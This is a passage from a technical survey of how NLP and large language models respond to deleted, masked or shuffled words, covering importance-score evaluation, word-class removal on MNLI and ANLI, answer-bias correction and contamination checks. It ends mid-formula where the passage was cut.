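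The method of removing words also affects how much accuracy a model loses. Hase and colleagues removed random words from SNLI items and short film reviews in five ways and measured the drop in accuracy for BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with a mask or blocked the model's attention to them. Deleting words was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention. Averaging over plausible substitutes from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it produces more natural text. Accuracy is only a rough guide to how familiar the altered text is to the model, since a plausible substitute can change the meaning of a sentence.

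### Retraining after the removal

The method of Hooker and colleagues, remove and retrain, makes the damage familiar. It tests whether a set of importance scores is any good:

1. Score every part of every input in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the highest-scoring parts, for example the top 10%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model on the damaged training set and measure its accuracy on the damaged test set.
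4. Compare the result with that of a model trained after random removals of the same size.

Good scores should lower accuracy more than random removal does. In the image experiments, the basic scoring methods did no better than random choice.

Redundant cues are still a problem. If "great" is masked in the review "The movie is great. I really liked it", a new model can learn to use "liked" instead. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to text and dealt with this by recalculating the importance scores after each round of masking and retraining. "Liked" then scores as important and is masked in the next round.

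They tested four scoring methods, though not leave-one-out, on eight datasets. A score of 100% would mean that accuracy dropped immediately to the level it has when every word is masked, and 0% would mean that the method did no better than masking words at random. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, scored 56.7% on SNLI for RoBERTa but −13.9% for an LSTM, an older type of network. A scoring method that works for one model may therefore fail for another.

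Retraining would be very expensive with a large language model, since the image study needed 540 modified datasets and five training runs for each condition. Masking can also reveal the label. If a researcher follows the scores and masks "bad" only in negative reviews, any "bad" that remains indicates a positive review. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the method consistently favours blurry importance maps.

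The main limit of retraining is that it tests a different model from the original. Even if the original judged reviews by their ratings alone, a new model trained without ratings could learn to use words such as "tedious" and do almost as well. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and say their results apply to a type of model, not to any particular trained model.

### Making masked text familiar in advance

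A model whose training included masked text does not need retraining for each test. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training item with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the words. The resulting models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones on text with missing words, but lost an average of 0.7 points on complete text across six datasets.

This training also changed which explanations looked good. One common test keeps only the words an explanation selects and measures how far the model's confidence falls. With ordinary BERT models on SNLI, even a random search found selections that did not lower confidence. After training on damaged copies, the best selections from the same search lowered it by 15 points. Part of the earlier success therefore came from the models' odd confidence on fragments, the same weakness that input reduction exposes.

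Madsen and colleagues masked words in half of each training batch, choosing a random share between 0% and 100% for each item. RoBERTa lost no accuracy on complete text across 16 datasets, although training took up to about twice as long. With every word masked, it now did about as well as always giving the most common label, as it should. Leave-one-out and a search for the most damaging order of masking gave the best importance scores. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers judged scores by how much accuracy fell when they masked the highest-scoring words, and both methods choose words by masking them.

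Unlike remove and retrain, this method can test the same model that people use. But developers must choose it before training, so it cannot explain an existing model. A new model trained with masking may rely on different cues from the existing one, because masking is also a regulariser. The method also does not transfer directly to models that generate text one word at a time, including most current chatbots.

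### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

None of these repairs establishes which words a model really used. To know this, Bastings and colleagues planted a shortcut themselves. They enlarged three text classification datasets by 20% each with copies of existing items, and inserted made-up tokens into the copies. These tokens determined the label regardless of the rest of the text.

Before testing any scoring method, they checked that the models had learned the shortcut. Models trained on the enlarged data scored at least 99.7% on new items containing the tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Any good importance ranking should therefore place the planted tokens at the top.

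The study tested LIME, a method related to leave-one-out, but not leave-one-out itself. LIME removes many random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. The table compares LIME with the size of the gradient on IMDB reviews by the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top.

| Planted shortcut | LIME, BERT | Gradient, BERT | LIME, LSTM | Gradient, LSTM |
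|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token gives the label | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A token gives the label only if a second one is present | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| The order of two tokens gives the label | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

A method that succeeds with a single token may therefore fail with a pair. LIME also worked better on average when it replaced words with a placeholder than when it deleted them. For BERT, the placeholder for unknown words usually worked better than the mask, probably because it had appeared in BERT's training data for the task.

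In many of the planted items, the review also supported the planted label, so the model had two cues for the same label. The researchers therefore repeated the test with tokens that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends testing methods on planted shortcuts because people who mark the important words in a text can only say which words they would use themselves. But planted cues are unusually clean. Negation words in MNLI go with the contradiction label only about three quarters of the time, and a model may combine such a cue with others. A method that finds a planted shortcut may therefore still miss a weaker, natural one, although a method that misses the planted shortcut is clearly unreliable for cues of that kind.

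### Long prompts and large language models

Large language models usually answer with a whole text, so researchers remove part of the prompt and measure how much less likely the same answer becomes. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies this to the record of an AI agent's actions. It scores each component by how much the average log-probability of the words in a later action falls when that component is removed.

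Removing each word of a long prompt in turn would take thousands of runs. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, made the calculation more than 300 times faster by reusing earlier computations, testing large blocks before small ones and using a smaller model in place of the large one. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt. For an error of about ε, it grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε. The proof assumes that the joint effects of many words fade quickly, and their tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, were consistent with this. Their method gradually reduces the model's attention to a word instead of deleting the word, so it measures the effect of a slightly different kind of removal.

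Faster calculation does not solve the problem of redundant cues. The problem is worse in large language models because one of the cues may be in the model's memory. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe a prompt with a passage saying that a command works in version 1 of a programming library. If the model already knows this, removing the passage changes nothing, so a passage that supports the answer looks irrelevant. They compared the rankings that four methods gave before and after a model learned such material in training. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

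The objection about strange inputs still applies. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural text can make a large language model behave in unexpected ways, such as refusing to answer. *ICE* (2026) compared deletion with replacement by retrieved text and found that the choice can change the verdict on an explanation. With replacement, GPT-2's result for Hindi rose from 65.4% to 68.8%, while Llama 3.1's fell to 35.1%, low enough to count as "anti-faithful". *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which tested six models, therefore advises comparing results only when the method of removal is the same.

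Some researchers avoid leaving gaps in the text. *Noiser* (2025) adds limited noise to the numbers that represent each word. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to rewrite the input so that a whole concept changes but the text still reads naturally. On one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival affected two models' answers relatively strongly, but their explanations often omitted it.

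Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, correct such omissions by deleting every concept that the model's explanation does not mention and asking the question again. On two datasets, this made explanations match the real influences on the answer more closely than asking the model to be faithful did. However, the improved explanation explains the model's answer to the shortened text, and the model may have reached its first answer in another way.

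## Removing whole classes of words to find what a benchmark rewards

Deleting one word at a time helps explain a single prediction. To find out what a whole benchmark rewards, researchers use a program to tag every word in it by part of speech, then remove all the words with a certain tag, such as nouns, or keep only those with certain tags, such as nouns and verbs. If a model still does well without words that a person would need, something else in the data is helping it.

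Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, introduced this test for NLI. One MNLI item looks like this without its nouns:

- Premise: To be sure, not all are.
- Hypothesis: Every single is a.
- Label: contradiction.

BERT correctly labelled one sentence pair after its nouns were removed. Many people could too, because "not all" in one sentence conflicts with "every single" in the other, whatever the missing nouns are. BERT also correctly answered "entailment" when the premise was "The, or Where the?" and the hypothesis was "The of saving", though a person would have no reason to choose that answer. A good score without nouns can therefore come from real inference as well as from cues and lucky guesses.

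### Earlier results for BERT and RoBERTa

After training on ordinary MNLI text, BERT scored 83.7% on complete items and 69.8% without nouns, a retained share (R) of 72. It scored 74.0% without verbs and 79.3% without determiners such as "the" and "every". Deleting adverbs lowered the score to 72.4%, nearly as much as deleting nouns, although the test items contain more than four times as many nouns as adverbs. This is likely because "not" and "never" are tagged as adverbs.

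Talman and colleagues also tested a larger version of RoBERTa on the three rounds of ANLI. Without nouns, its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 43.7% in the first round, from 48.9% to 36.0% in the second and from 44.4% to 32.4% in the third. The last two drops are smaller than BERT's 14 points on MNLI, but they left the model close to chance. The researchers concluded that ANLI contains fewer cues and is the better test.

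*How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to eight tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. The results varied greatly by task. Removing nouns lowered RoBERTa's accuracy in judging the sentiment of film reviews only from 94.6% to 87.3%, but its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical (a correlation multiplied by 100) fell from 64.1 to 17.8.

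Neither result is good evidence about shortcuts. "An unclassifiably awful in - and" is still clearly negative, so a model should classify it correctly. Removing the nouns from a grammatical sentence usually makes it ungrammatical, so a model that correctly detects this scores lower.

The researchers also looked for cues that remained after nouns were removed from MRPC, a test of whether two news sentences mean the same thing. Of the pairs that RoBERTa classified correctly without nouns, 76% still contained a word in one sentence and a paraphrase of it in the other. Without the same figure for the pairs it misclassified, it is hard to know whether the paraphrases helped. RoBERTa may also have inferred some of the missing nouns. It could predict a masked noun in 34.1% of otherwise complete MRPC sentences, but in only 14.7% when the other nouns were missing too.

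### Large language models without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated these experiments in November 2026 with eight large language models. Four have public weights, and the researchers could use the other four only as online services. Unlike the RoBERTa models in the table, none of the eight was trained specifically for the tests.

| | MNLI, complete items | MNLI without nouns, R | ANLI, complete items | ANLI without nouns, R |
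|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

All the systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance scores on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Since this gap appears in such different models, it probably comes mainly from the datasets. Model size made little difference to the share kept on MNLI by the two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data. They kept 70% and 68%, although the larger one scored 10 points higher on complete ANLI items. One pair of models is weak evidence about size in general.

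Other word classes give a more detailed picture. The ranges below cover the four models with public weights.

| Words removed | MNLI, R | ANLI, R |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 47–70 | 14–29 |
| Verbs | 66–79 | 49–60 |
| Adjectives | 77–82 | 64–72 |
| Adverbs | 73–77 | 82–84 |
| Numbers | 96–98 | 65–71 |
| Determiners | 91–93 | 91–93 |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 30–38 | 8–23 |

Deleting numbers hardly affected MNLI scores but lowered the models' above-chance score on ANLI by about a third, so many ANLI items probably depend on dates and quantities. ANLI is not more sensitive to every deletion, though. Deleting adverbs, including "not" and "never", lowered scores more on MNLI, which fits the earlier finding that negation is a strong cue there.

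The researchers also put examples without nouns in the prompt, to imitate training on corrupted text. Such training had helped RoBERTa with items that lacked nouns, but five examples without nouns had no comparable effect on the OLMo models. On MNLI, OLMo 3 32B had an R of 72 whether the examples were complete or lacked nouns.

Grok 4.7 is the only one of the eight models that reasons before answering, and the only one with similar retained shares on the two datasets (43 and 38). This could mean that reasoning makes a model less dependent on MNLI's cues, but the evidence is thin. The researchers tested it on only 400 items per task, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about five points either way, or 13 points of R on MNLI. Grok's figures also lack a correction that most of the other models' figures include.

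### Answer bias and centred accuracy

The correction deals with answer bias. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items when their nouns were removed, compared with 52% of complete items. Muse Glimmer 30B did so for 96% of the items without nouns. Such a model may still assign "contradiction" a higher probability for real contradictions than for other items, but its bias toward another answer hides the difference.

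Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore calculate centred accuracy. A model gives each possible answer a score, usually the logarithm of its probability. For every answer, they subtract its average score across all items:

centred score of answer y for item i = score of y for item i − average score of y over all items

The model's new answer is the one with the highest centred score. The calculation does not use the correct labels. In this invented example, the model answers "neutral" every time, and the average scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 1, 6 and 1.

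| Correct label | Scores (entailment, neutral, contradiction) | Original answer | Centred scores | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2, 5, 0 | neutral | 1, −1, −1 | entailment |
| Neutral | 0, 7, 0 | neutral | −1, 1, −1 | neutral |
| Contradiction | 1, 6, 3 | neutral | 0, 0, 2 | contradiction |

Raw accuracy is one in three, the same as guessing, although the scores contain enough information to label every item correctly. In practice, the gains from centring are smaller but can still change a conclusion. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro keeps 22% of its above-chance MNLI score by raw accuracy and 49% by centred accuracy. For GPT-4o, centring reduces the loss from 28.2 to 20.9 points. The OLMo models have less answer bias, so centring changes their results less.

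Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 did not return scores for each answer, so their results are not corrected for answer bias. The paper says that every system except Grok keeps at least twice as much on MNLI as on ANLI, but Mistral's shares are 36 and 23, a ratio of about 1.6. If answer bias lowered Grok's MNLI result as much as it lowered DeepSeek's, correcting for it could restore much of the usual gap between the two benchmarks.

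Other researchers use similar corrections on ordinary text. One older method estimates a model's bias by replacing the input with "N/A". Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that this can fail for pairs of sentences, because two identical "N/A" fields look like entailment. They instead subtract the model's average output over real test items, which is essentially the same as centring.

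In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found answer bias in 12 models on complete SNLI and MNLI items. Llama 3.1 8B never answered "contradiction", and subtracting average scores raised its MNLI accuracy from 49.2% to 59.1%. A correction calculated for one dataset worked well on another in only 22% of cases, and on a different model or prompt in only 10%, so researchers need to recalculate it for each way of corrupting the input. Bhatt and Ivanova calculate the averages on a sample with equal numbers of each label, because if 60% of items were neutral, a model would be right to choose that answer more often, and correcting for it could do harm.

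Answer bias also affected one of the earlier results for trained models. In the 2022 GLUE study, RoBERTa scored 47.3% on RTE, a small test with two labels, after training without nouns. That is exactly the share of entailment items in the test, so the model had probably given the same answer every time. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiment, it scored 62.9%. The first score was partly the result of a failed training run, and so overstated how much the model depended on nouns.

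Letting models answer in their own words causes different problems. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed word classes from prompts for eight recent models. GPT-5.4 solved 90.8% of the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K when they were complete, 82.8% without words such as determiners and prepositions, and 41.5% with only nouns, verbs and numbers. However, the study also reduced the maximum answer length as it deleted more words. On a set of yes/no questions, GPT-4o scored 5.7% with only nouns and numbers left, far below chance, so it must often have given no usable answer. The low scores therefore do not show how much the missing words mattered.

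Talman and Chatzikyriakidis avoid this with the public models by comparing only the scores of the permitted answers. But they use a single prompt template for each task, and different wording could change the absolute figures.

### Memorised items or surviving cues

Large language models are trained on huge collections of web text, which may include test material from the benchmarks, a problem called contamination. A model might therefore do well on corrupted MNLI items because it has seen the originals. Contamination could also explain the gap between MNLI and ANLI, because MNLI is old and widely available. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this explanation with three indicators of contamination.

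When asked to fill in a masked word, Qwen3.8-27B recovered the exact word in 43% to 70% of items from sentence-pair tests, but it could often copy the word from the other sentence. When the researchers masked only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 23% to 35% and was about as high for ANLI as for MNLI.

The second indicator, Min-K%++, measures the probability a model assigns to the least likely words of a text. Unusually high values suggest that the model was trained on the text. For OLMo 3 32B, the values were highest on the first two rounds of ANLI, not on MNLI.

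For the third, the researchers searched the public training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model, for sequences of 13 words from the test items. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round and 71% from its second, but only 21% of MNLI's. The premises in these two ANLI rounds come from Wikipedia, which explains both this result and the previous one. Long hypotheses from either dataset rarely appeared, so the models had probably seen ANLI's source texts but not many complete test items.

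Corrupting the text reduced performance more on ANLI than on MNLI, the opposite of what would be expected if seeing the source text made models more robust. The researchers also compared items whose premises their search had found with the rest. Only seven of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and corruptions showed a reliable difference, in both directions, and about four would be expected by chance. These results are evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but they don't prove that the models had never seen the tests, because the search could not detect paraphrased copies and the training data of most of the models are secret.

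The other possible explanation is that cues remain after the corruption. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone and used it to split the test items into easy and hard ones, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. If cues in the hypothesis keep scores up, easy items should lose less accuracy than hard ones only when the corruption leaves those cues in place.

On MNLI, the three most robust large language models lost fewer points on easy items than on hard ones when nouns were removed. The difference was 7.5 points for OLMo 3 32B, 4.0 for OLMo 3 7B and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B. When only nouns and verbs remained, the models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on easy items than on hard ones. That corruption deletes "not", "no" and "never", along with other function words such as prepositions and determiners.

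The online models did not follow this pattern on MNLI. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 showed no reliable difference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed one only when the whole premise was missing, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on easy items when nouns were missing. These models may rely on memorisation or on cues that a hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect. One such cue depends on comparing the two sentences. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) reports that models tend to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis uses a more common expression than the premise, such as "run" after "sprint". According to *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), training on NLI data makes models rely more on word frequency.

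### New items, with and without cues

To rule out memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new items. They took the premises from Wikipedia text too recent for any of the tested models to have seen, and excluded sentences that shared any 13-word sequence with OLMo's training data. Two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote most of the hypotheses. For 168 items, they followed MNLI's original instructions and examples. For another 148, their instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 items paired sentences from earlier and later versions of Wikipedia articles.

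Two invented hypotheses illustrate the difference. Both contradict the premise "A museum opened in Lyon."

| | MNLI style | Without the usual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Complete hypothesis | No museum opened in Lyon. | The museum opened in Paris. |
| Without nouns | No opened in. | The opened in. |
| Only nouns and verbs | museum opened Lyon | museum opened Paris |

Deleting the nouns leaves "no" in the first hypothesis but removes the conflict between Lyon and Paris from the second. Keeping only nouns and verbs does the reverse. If models depend on the usual cues, items in MNLI style should therefore survive the first corruption better and the second one worse. The retained shares in the real experiment followed this pattern:

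| | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50 | 42 | not tested | not tested |

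The order of the results reversed between the two corruptions in all seven models tested under both. This reversal is the study's decisive evidence that robustness depends on which words carry the label information and whether the corruption removes them. The first two columns alone could have other explanations, such as the MNLI-style items being easier or their shorter hypotheses being less affected by any deletion. But in either case, the models should have scored higher on those items under both corruptions. Memorisation cannot explain the reversal either, since the items were new to all the models.

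This result is weaker evidence of how the models use those words. "No" is a cue in MNLI, but it also contributes to the sentence's meaning. A model that reasoned correctly from the remaining words could recognise that "No opened in" contradicts "A opened in", but would miss the contradiction once "no" was removed, so it would show the same reversal without relying on a shortcut.

Splitting the items into easy and hard gives stronger evidence of a shortcut. When nouns were removed from the new MNLI-style items, scores fell 11 to 28 points less on those the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly than on the rest. The difference was reliable for seven of the eight models, including all the online ones. They can apparently exploit the same cues, even though the effect did not appear on MNLI.

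When only nouns and verbs remained, putting the adverbs back raised R for the four public models by 19 to 24 points on the original MNLI items, but by 1 to 5 points on ANLI. Putting the adjectives back raised it by 16 to 19 points on MNLI and 5 to 15 points on ANLI. Adverbs like "not" are therefore a plausible source of much of the difference. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) found that deleting function words hurts models more than masking them, so models also use the positions of these words, and losing those positions may cause some of the loss.

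The new items have several weaknesses. Fourteen volunteers, none native English speakers, checked the labels, and most items had only one annotator. The researchers kept an item only if every label it received matched the intended one, which probably removed many difficult cases. The models then scored 93% to 100% on the complete items, far above their MNLI results. The comparison between the two styles is more reliable than the absolute figures.

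The term "cue-free" may also be too strong, because text written by language models can contain cues of its own. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) had three language models write new hypotheses for SNLI premises. BERT could label 86% to 96% of them correctly without the premise, compared with 72% for hypotheses written by people. GPT-4, for example, used "swimming" mostly in contradictions. The classifier that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used labelled only 41.9% of the cue-free items correctly, but it was trained on MNLI, so it could not have recognised any new cues introduced by Llama 4 Maverick or GPT-5.5.

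### When the model already knows the answer

A model can also be robust because it does not need the text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test that supplies passages from research papers as evidence. They corrupted the passages but not the questions. A classifier given only the questions did no better on recent test sets than always giving the most common answer, so the questions' wording offered no obvious shortcut.

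Without good evidence, most models tended to answer "yes". The researchers therefore used AUC, which a constant preference for "yes" does not affect. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher "yes" score to a randomly chosen question whose answer is yes than to one whose answer is no, so chance is 50%. The table shows the share of above-chance AUC that five models kept.

| | MNLI | BioASQ |
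|---|---|---|
| No premise or evidence | 26–51 | 64–89 |
| Premise and hypothesis, or evidence, without nouns | 55–79 | 88–98 |
| Only nouns and verbs left in the same text | 38–47 | 83–96 |

The models did well on BioASQ even without evidence, most likely because they already knew the biomedical facts. Removing function words from the evidence made little difference, unlike on MNLI. There was no sign that the models had memorised the test itself, since they kept about the same share of their performance without evidence on similar questions written after their training as on older ones. This comparison used questions that ask for a name or other fact. The models may still have known the answers to the new questions, because a new question can concern a fact published years earlier.

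Background knowledge may also complicate the comparison between MNLI and ANLI. If cues in the hypothesis fully explained the gap, models should keep much more of their score on MNLI than on ANLI when the premise is missing. Three of the six models with centred scores kept more on MNLI, but the other three kept more on ANLI. GPT-4o, for instance, had an R of 26 on MNLI and 37 on ANLI. Many ANLI hypotheses concern people, places and events from Wikipedia, so a model may label them using memorized facts. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* found that earlier models tended to answer "entailment" when a hypothesis matched facts they had memorized, whether or not it followed from the premise.

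## Shuffling words, sentences and reasoning steps

Unlike removing nouns or a premise, shuffling keeps all the words and changes only their order, so it tests whether a model's answer depends on word order. A model that treats text as an unordered collection of words (a "bag of words") cannot distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor". HANS also tests for this weakness, but researchers can use shuffling to look for it in any dataset.

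### What each kind of shuffle preserves

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers can shuffle tokens, words, n-grams (groups of n neighbouring words) or whole sentences. This invented example uses the text "The chef chopped the unwashed onions. She fried them." The model splits "chopped" into "chop" and "ped", and "unwashed" into "un" and "washed". All rows except the first show only the first sentence of the text.

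| Unit | Result | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | She fried them. The chef chopped the unwashed onions. | Each sentence, but not the order of events |
| Groups of three words | the unwashed onions The chef chopped | Most phrases |
| Pairs of words | unwashed onions The chef chopped the | Some phrases |
| Words | unwashed The onions chopped chef the | The words alone |
| Tokens | ped the onions un chef washed The chop | Short words and fragments |

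Studies also differ in how thoroughly they shuffle. Some accept any order that differs from the original, some require every word to change position, and some reshuffle until every pair of neighbouring words has been separated. The first rule can leave much of a short sentence intact.

### Shuffled test items

In 2020 and 2021, three groups shuffled the text of test items for BERT and similar models after ordinary training. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) used GLUE tasks with two possible labels. They kept only items that a model had answered correctly, with equal numbers of each label, so the score before shuffling was 100% and chance was 50%. They then shuffled the words in one sentence of each item and averaged the results across BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT.

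| Task | Single words shuffled | Groups of three shuffled | R, single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 56.4% | 1 |
| Does one text entail the other? (RTE) | 75.7% | 85.2% | 51 |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% | 89.0% | 66 |
| Do two news sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 89.4% | 68 |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 90.6% | 68 |
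| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 95.3% | 79 |

The models kept at least three quarters of their correct answers on every task except grammar. As with missing nouns, the results on grammar and film reviews provide little evidence about shortcuts. A review like "the film's performances are thrilling" is clearly positive with its words in any order.

Swapping two nouns gives a clearer test, because the sentence stays grammatical but its meaning usually changes. Pham and colleagues turned "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" Models judging whether two questions were duplicates still gave the same answer 86.9% of the time after such swaps. Half of the question pairs were duplicates, so even if every changed answer came from that half, the swap changed the answer for only about a quarter of the duplicates.

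Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled the words in both the premise and the hypothesis of each NLI item in 100 ways. Their best-known result is that for 98.7% of MNLI items, RoBERTa gave the correct label for at least one shuffled version, although it labelled only 90.6% of the originals correctly. This result is not very informative, because a model that guessed at random would also almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts.

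Their other figures are more informative. RoBERTa correctly labelled 70.7% of the shuffled versions of items it had originally labelled correctly, and 38.3% of the shuffled versions of items it had originally got wrong. These figures imply an accuracy of about 67% on shuffled MNLI items, or an R of about 59. A pure bag-of-words model would score 100% and 0% on the two measures, so RoBERTa did use word order to some extent. It used order more than InferSent, an older network, which kept the correct label for 84.2% of shuffled versions. On the first round of ANLI, RoBERTa kept the correct label for only 39.2%, close to chance.

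People do much worse than RoBERTa at labelling shuffled NLI items. Two NLI experts labelled 200 shuffled items from MNLI and got 58.1% and 37.8% right. The researchers had selected only items that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) rearranged the words in the hypothesis but not the premise. RoBERTa kept its answer for 79.4% of MNLI items after random shuffling and for 79.1% after alphabetical sorting. Its average confidence on the sorted hypotheses was about 95%. When the hypothesis was replaced with an alphabetical list of the premise's words, RoBERTa answered "entailment" 90.5% of the time. This fits the word-overlap shortcut that HANS tests for.

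Gupta and colleagues argue that a shuffled sentence has no meaning and therefore no correct label, so a reliable model should choose a label at random and with low confidence. Crowd workers came close to choosing at random, labelling only 35% of altered items correctly, compared with 77% of the originals. But the altered items also included some with words deleted or replaced. Shuffled sentences also may not always be meaningless, since many people can work out what "unwashed The onions chopped chef the" is supposed to say.

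The models could learn to recognise such text. Gupta and colleagues added "invalid" as a fourth label and trained RoBERTa on altered items. It then detected 97.1% of them, while its accuracy on ordinary MNLI items fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to make uncertain predictions on shuffled items, and its ordinary accuracy did not fall. The models could therefore use information about order, but ordinary training had done little to make them use it.

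### Pre-training on shuffled text

All of these models had been pre-trained on huge amounts of normal text before learning a particular task. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked how much of the models' success depended on word order during pre-training. They pre-trained versions of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words shuffled within each sentence, then trained and tested them on tasks in normal English.

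Three comparison models show what the shuffled text still provided. The first was pre-trained on normal text but lacked position embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position, so it could not use word order at any stage. The second was pre-trained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, and the third had no pre-training. Besides MNLI and RTE, the table includes PAWS, a paraphrase test with some sentence pairs that use nearly the same words but differ in meaning.

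| Pre-training | MNLI | RTE | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1% | 73.6% | 94.5% |
| Groups of four words shuffled | 83.8% | 70.9% | 94.3% |
| Single words shuffled | 82.6% | 68.5% | 89.7% |
| Normal text, no position embeddings | 63.4% | 54.8% | 57.2% |
| Words drawn at random | 71.9% | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| None | 65.7% | 53.0% | 56.6% |

Shuffling single words lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.3 points across the tasks scored that way. Learning which words tend to occur in the same sentence was apparently enough to gain most of the benefit of pre-training. Models without position embeddings did poorly, so word order still mattered at some stage, most likely during the later training on each task.

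To check this, the researchers shuffled the task's training data as well and tested on normal text. Accuracy barely fell on QQP and QNLI, so those tasks require little information about word order. It fell noticeably on the other tasks, especially RTE, PAWS and the grammar task. The models had therefore been learning to use word order from the training data for those tasks.

Shuffled pre-training did more damage to grammar. In one test, models without further training chose between the singular and plural forms of a verb separated from its subject by another noun. The normal model preferred the correct form 91.2% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the model pre-trained on shuffled words and 50% for chance. This difference was mostly not visible in the benchmark results.

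### Order that survives the shuffle

A shuffled text can still contain clues to its original order. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) examined the same pre-trained models by training a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal representations of two words, which came first in a normal sentence. The classifier was right about 80% to 82% of the time for the normal model, 65% to 72% for the one pre-trained on shuffled words and 50% to 53% for the one without position embeddings.

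They identified three ways in which information about order could get through:

- The earlier study shuffled words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed together in the right order. A model could learn from them that neighbouring tokens belong together.
- Some neighbouring words in short sentences end up next to each other again by chance.
- Some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones, so the words give a hint about sentence length and thus about the possible positions.

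To isolate the third clue, they trained small models on random words. The models learned no relation between positions when the words were unrelated to sentence length, but learned some when short and long sentences drew on different words. "Shuffled" pre-training therefore left some information about order, although the experiment does not measure how much that information contributed to the benchmark scores.

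A second reply concerns the unit of measurement. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, measured how far a change moves the characters of a text and how many pairs of neighbouring characters survive. For a text of k characters, the first measure is:

displacement = (1/k²) × Σ |new position − old position|

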